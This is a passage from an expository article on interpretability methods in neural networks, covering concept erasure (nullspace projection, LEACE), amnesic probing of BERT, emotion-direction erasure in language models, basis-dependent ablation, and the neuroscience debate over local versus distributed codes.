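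Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, tested the method on GloVe word vectors. They labeled 7,500 words as male-biased and 7,500 as female-biased according to their position along the direction from "she" to "he", so it isn't surprising that a linear classifier could separate the two groups perfectly. After 35 rounds of erasure, its accuracy was 49.3%. But a small nonlinear network still got 85.0% right, and the words' neighbors in the vector space still largely reflected the original bias. The method had removed only what a linear classifier could use. (A different nonlinear classifier did no better than chance, so the failure of one probe is weak evidence that information is gone.)

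Ravfogel and colleagues also erased ten directions that earlier researchers had chosen by hand, such as the differences between "she" and "he" and between "woman" and "man". One of these directions had been used to define the labels. A linear classifier could still sort 80.7% of the words, compared with 54.4% after ten rounds of Ravfogel and colleagues' own method. Removing the most obvious direction can therefore be as inconclusive as removing the most informative unit, because other directions are correlated with what was removed.

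They inferred that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions, but the number of rounds can exceed the number of directions that need to be removed. In the earlier pair of units, one carries the feature plus noise and the other carries only the noise. The best classifier subtracts the second from the first. Erasing that difference leaves the sum of the two units, from which a new classifier can still partly read the feature, so a second round is needed, and it erases what remains of both units. The class averages differ only along the first unit, so erasing that unit alone would have removed the feature completely and preserved the noise unit. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports a similar result with real word vectors. One projection along the difference between the class averages protected against linear decoding about as well as 35 rounds of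 the iterative method, and it disturbed the rest of the space less.

A theorem in *LEACE* (2023) explains why. It states that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average activity. (Better here means a lower average loss, for any convex loss function, which includes the log-loss of ordinary logistic regression.) The paper then derives the smallest change to the activity that makes the averages equal:

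$$r(\mathbf{x})=\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{W}^{+}\mathbf{P}\mathbf{W}\,(\mathbf{x}-E[\mathbf{x}])$$

The matrix **W** rescales the activity so that it varies equally in all directions, **P** picks out the part along which the class averages differ, and **W**⁺ undoes the rescaling. This removes at most one direction for a feature with two classes (*Erasing the Wrong Thing*, 2026), and at most *k* − 1 for a feature with *k* classes. Subtracting a direction, as in the previous section, gives the same result only if the activity averages zero, varies equally in every direction and is uncorrelated across units (*MidSteer*, 2026).

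A unit can still carry information about the class when its average activity is the same for both classes. Suppose its activity is always 0 for one class, and for the other it is 2 a third of the time and −1 the rest of the time. Both averages are 0, so the method would leave the unit unchanged, but a readout that checks whether the activity is 0 would always identify the class correctly. The raw activity also ranks the classes better than chance, with an AUC of 0.67, because it is higher for the first class in two thirds of pairs. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes this point about AUC in general terms.

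For the same reason, the nonlinear layers after the erasure may recover a feature that no linear probe can still detect. *LEACE* proposes repeating the erasure at every layer to prevent this.

### Information the network does not use

Researchers can also test whether a network uses a feature by erasing it and checking the network's own output. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT in *Amnesic Probing*. They used iterative nullspace projection to erase directions from its 768-dimensional final layer, then measured how often the model still predicted the right word. As a control, they erased the same number of random directions.

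| Feature | Probe accuracy before erasure | Directions erased | Words right, intact | Words right, random directions erased | Words right, feature erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.0% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 94.0% | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Parts of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 264 | 94.1% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Parts of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 585 | 94.1% | 56.5% | 12.3% |
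| Grammatical relations | 76.0% | 738 | 94.1% | 12.3% | 7.1% |

A probe can identify whether a word starts a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for always giving the more common answer. Yet erasing that information didn't harm word prediction at all. So if accuracy survived the loss of this layer's best phrase-boundary unit, we would learn nothing from that about how the network predicts words.

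This conclusion holds for visible words, where BERT mostly has to reproduce a word from its input. When the word was hidden, as in BERT's training, erasing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, and erasing information about where they end lowered it by 1.5. Erasing random directions lowered it by 0.3 and 0.4 points, respectively. The model may therefore use phrase boundaries a little when it predicts hidden words.

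The large losses for grammar are harder to interpret. By the theorem above, erasing 44 directions would have been enough to hide 45 tags from every linear classifier, but the researchers erased 585. The random control shows that removing so many directions does serious damage whatever they represent. To check whether the erasure had removed other information, Elazar and colleagues restored the correct labels to the model and retrained its output stage. Accuracy returned to 92.7% for the 45 tags but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so erasing grammatical relations had also removed information other than the labels.

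When erasure leaves the output unchanged, the network may still use the feature, because the researcher may have erased the wrong copy. Tucker and colleagues give the example of a layer that holds the same grammatical information twice. If the probe learned to read one copy and the network uses the other, changing the probe's copy has no effect on the network. They therefore train the probe with dropout, which randomly removes parts of its input so that it can't rely on a single copy. When they used such probes to change BERT's internal representation of a sentence's grammar, they found effects on the output that ordinary probes had missed, including in a version trained to answer questions. Iterative nullspace projection also offers some protection, because the classifier trained in the next round can find a copy that the previous one missed.

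### Erasing sentiment and emotion

Sentiment is a useful case for comparing units with directions, because the best-known informative unit tracks sentiment, and deleting it lowered accuracy by less than 1 point. In *Nine Emotion Centroids*, Radwan (2026) looked for a sentiment direction in newer language models. He averaged each model's activity over about 50 short paragraphs for each of eight emotions and a neutral category, and took the direction along which the nine averages differed most. He then erased that direction at every layer and every token while the model read sentences from film reviews.

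| Model | Intact | Sentiment direction erased | Loss in points | Average loss, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 88.0% | 82.5% | 5.5 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 84.4% | 68.6% | 15.8 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6% | 50.5% | 37.2 | 0.08 |

This pattern appears to fit a feature that many units share and one direction carries, but the scores come from a fixed probe that Radwan trained on the unaltered activity. Part of the loss may therefore come from the replacement value, as with clamping a unit to zero, and a retrained probe might score much higher than 50.5%. The steering results also raise doubts about what the loss measures, because adding the direction to the activity changed the sentiment of generated text in Llama and Mistral models but not in the Qwen family, where erasing it caused the greatest loss.

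The random control was also small, with three directions per model. Random directions are a lenient comparison too, because activity in language models tends to vary much more along some directions than others, and a random direction usually captures little of that variation.

*Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) addressed both problems. Khan, Bin Ather and colleagues used 50 random controls and replaced the probe with the model's own choice between the words "positive" and "negative". They derived directions for eight emotions from labeled comments. These directions span seven dimensions, and the researchers erased all seven at one layer of two small Qwen2.5 models. The table gives results for 600 tweets.

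| | 0.5 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Intact accuracy | 87.2% | 87.5% |
| Loss, emotion space erased | 9.3 points | 9.7 points |
| Loss, random seven-dimensional space erased | 0.8 points | 0.5 points |
| Share of activity changed, emotion space | 4.7% | 8.1% |
| Share of activity changed, random space | 0.8% | 0.35% |
| Extra loss from the emotion space, size of change matched | 2.4 points | 1.1 points |

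Erasing the emotion space changed the activity 6 to 23 times as much as erasing a random space, so a larger loss of accuracy was to be expected. When Khan and colleagues scaled the change down to match that of a random erasure, erasing the emotion space still reduced accuracy slightly more on the tweets. On sentences from film reviews, the extra losses were 0.7 and 0.6 points, and neither was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

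The matched comparison is stricter than it looks, though, because it no longer erases the emotion space completely. The share of activity changed grows with the square of the fraction removed, so to bring 4.7% down to 0.8%, the researchers could remove only about 40% of the activity in that space, and in the larger model only about 20%. The result therefore shows how sensitive the model is to small changes along the emotion directions, but not how well it would do without them. A better control for complete erasure would be another seven-dimensional space with as much activity, such as one that tracks the topic of the text.

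Both models still had 77.8% accuracy on the tweets even after complete erasure of the emotion space. That space covered a little under 60% of the direction that best separated positive from negative tweets, so the rest of that direction was still available. The erasure was also applied at only one layer and not to the instruction tokens.

### The same layer in another basis

A researcher can remove a direction instead of a unit, so whether a code counts as distributed depends on the axes used to describe it. In the evenly spread layer, adding up the activity of all 100 units and dividing by 10 gives a single number with a separation of 4. If this number is the first coordinate in a new description, and the other 99 axes are at right angles to the first, the first coordinate carries all the information about the feature and the others carry none. The activity hasn't changed, and a linear probe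 without a penalty on its weights would score the same in either description. But the code now looks local, and removing its best coordinate reduces accuracy to 50%.

*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* compares the damage from zeroing ordinary channels with the damage from zeroing rotated coordinates in two image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet18. Zhou and colleagues applied a random rotation to the activity of a late layer, set one of the rotated coordinates to zero, and reversed the rotation before passing the activity on. Without the zeroing step, the two rotations cancel out and the network works normally.

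Removing a channel did more damage to the worst-hit class than removing a random direction. Overall accuracy showed the same difference, but it was tiny. These networks therefore tolerate the loss of a random mixture of channels better than the loss of a single channel, so the channels are not arbitrary axes. This is likely because the activation function acts on each channel separately, which favors aligning useful distinctions with channels. How well they align depends on training. When Zhou and colleagues trained AlexNet with dropout on the channels of its last convolutional layer, the worst-case damage fell sharply for every channel in that layer.

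Some directions in a layer's activity are better axes than its individual channels. *Local vs distributed representations* (2024) compared 80 units of ResNet50 with directions found by a method that breaks a layer's activity into recurring patterns. In experiments with 560 participants, people found the directions easier to interpret than the units. Setting a direction to zero also reduced the network's score for its answer more than setting a unit to zero did. Part of that difference may arise because a direction chosen to capture a common pattern may account for more of the layer's activity than one unit does.

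Testing units is still useful for studying fault tolerance, because neurons die and chips fail one component at a time, and accidents do not remove directions. Researchers who call a feature "distributed" should therefore specify whether they mean over units, the channels of a given layer, or the directions found by a given method.

### The debate over dedicated units

Neuroscientists and psychologists argued about much the same inference long before anyone ablated a language model. The *grandmother cell* theory holds that the brain has specific neurons for particular objects and people, such as one's grandmother. According to *Local vs distributed representations*, this was the dominant view when researchers searched for the preferred stimulus of each neuron in the visual cortex, but most now believe that the code is sparse and distributed. Fault tolerance has been a standard argument against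 the theory, because if it were true, a person who lost her grandmother cell would no longer recognize her grandmother.

In a 2009 article in *Psychological Review*, the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers argued that recordings of highly selective neurons fit local codes better than the distributed codes that neural network models of the time tended to learn, and that critics had misunderstood how local models behave. A local model can have many cells for the same person, so it can lose some of them and still recognize that person. Its units can also respond to other things. In a model of reading with one unit per word, the unit for "blue" may be partly active when the input is "blur", because the words look alike, but the model doesn't use that activity to identify "blur". A neuron that responds to several things may therefore still represent only one of them.

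David Plaut and James McClelland replied in the same journal the following year, arguing that Bowers had considered too narrow a range of distributed codes. A sparse distributed code can also contain highly selective units, so finding such units isn't evidence for a local code. They saw a deeper problem in saying what a local unit stands for. If a unit responds strongly to one dog, less to other dogs and a little to wolves, it isn't obvious whether it stands for that dog, dogs in general or something doglike, and anyone who proposes dedicated units has to pick one. In another reply, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and Gabriel Kreiman argued that local and distributed codes lie on a continuum, and that measuring how sparse a code is would be more useful than sorting codes into types.

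The dispute is hard to settle with recordings because they test each neuron on only a small sample of stimuli. If a neuron responds to one of 100 pictures and responds to other things at the same rate, it would respond to about 100 of the 10,000 things the subject can recognize. In the recording, though, it looks like a detector for the person in that one picture.

Removing one unit doesn't settle the dispute either, because both sides expect performance to survive. Their predictions differ more clearly when several units are removed together. If the "blue" units are dedicated, removing all of them should abolish recognition of "blue" and leave "blur" intact. If they are part of a shared code, recognition of words with overlapping patterns should get worse too. Hinton and colleagues saw a similar effect in their network of 20 words, where removing a single unit typically caused errors on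 several words. The airplane detectors that Bau and colleagues found in a scene classifier would be good candidates for testing joint removal in a modern network.

### Single transistors and whole games

Damaging a single part can also mislead in the opposite direction, by making a general-purpose part look dedicated. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the methods of neuroscience to a transistor-level simulation of the MOS 6502, a simple 1970s processor whose workings engineers know completely. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the processor's "behaviors". They then disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether each game would still start.

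Removing some transistors made no difference, removing others stopped all three games, and removing a few stopped just one. Each transistor performs an elementary operation, such as part of the addition of two binary numbers, and a game fails if its program needs that operation. Jonas and Kording therefore called it grossly misleading to infer, by the usual logic of lesion studies, that a transistor is specific to Donkey Kong because its loss stops only that game.

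A processor differs from a trained network in important ways, since its designers had little reason to include spare transistors and no learning process shaped it around the three games. But the example shows why the choice of tested behaviors matters. If the experiment had included only one game, every transistor that game needed would have looked equally specific to it. Similarly, a unit whose removal harms one class in an image classifier may compute something that many classes could use but only one needs. The transistors whose removal made no difference aren't evidence of a distributed code either, because the three games may never have depended on them.
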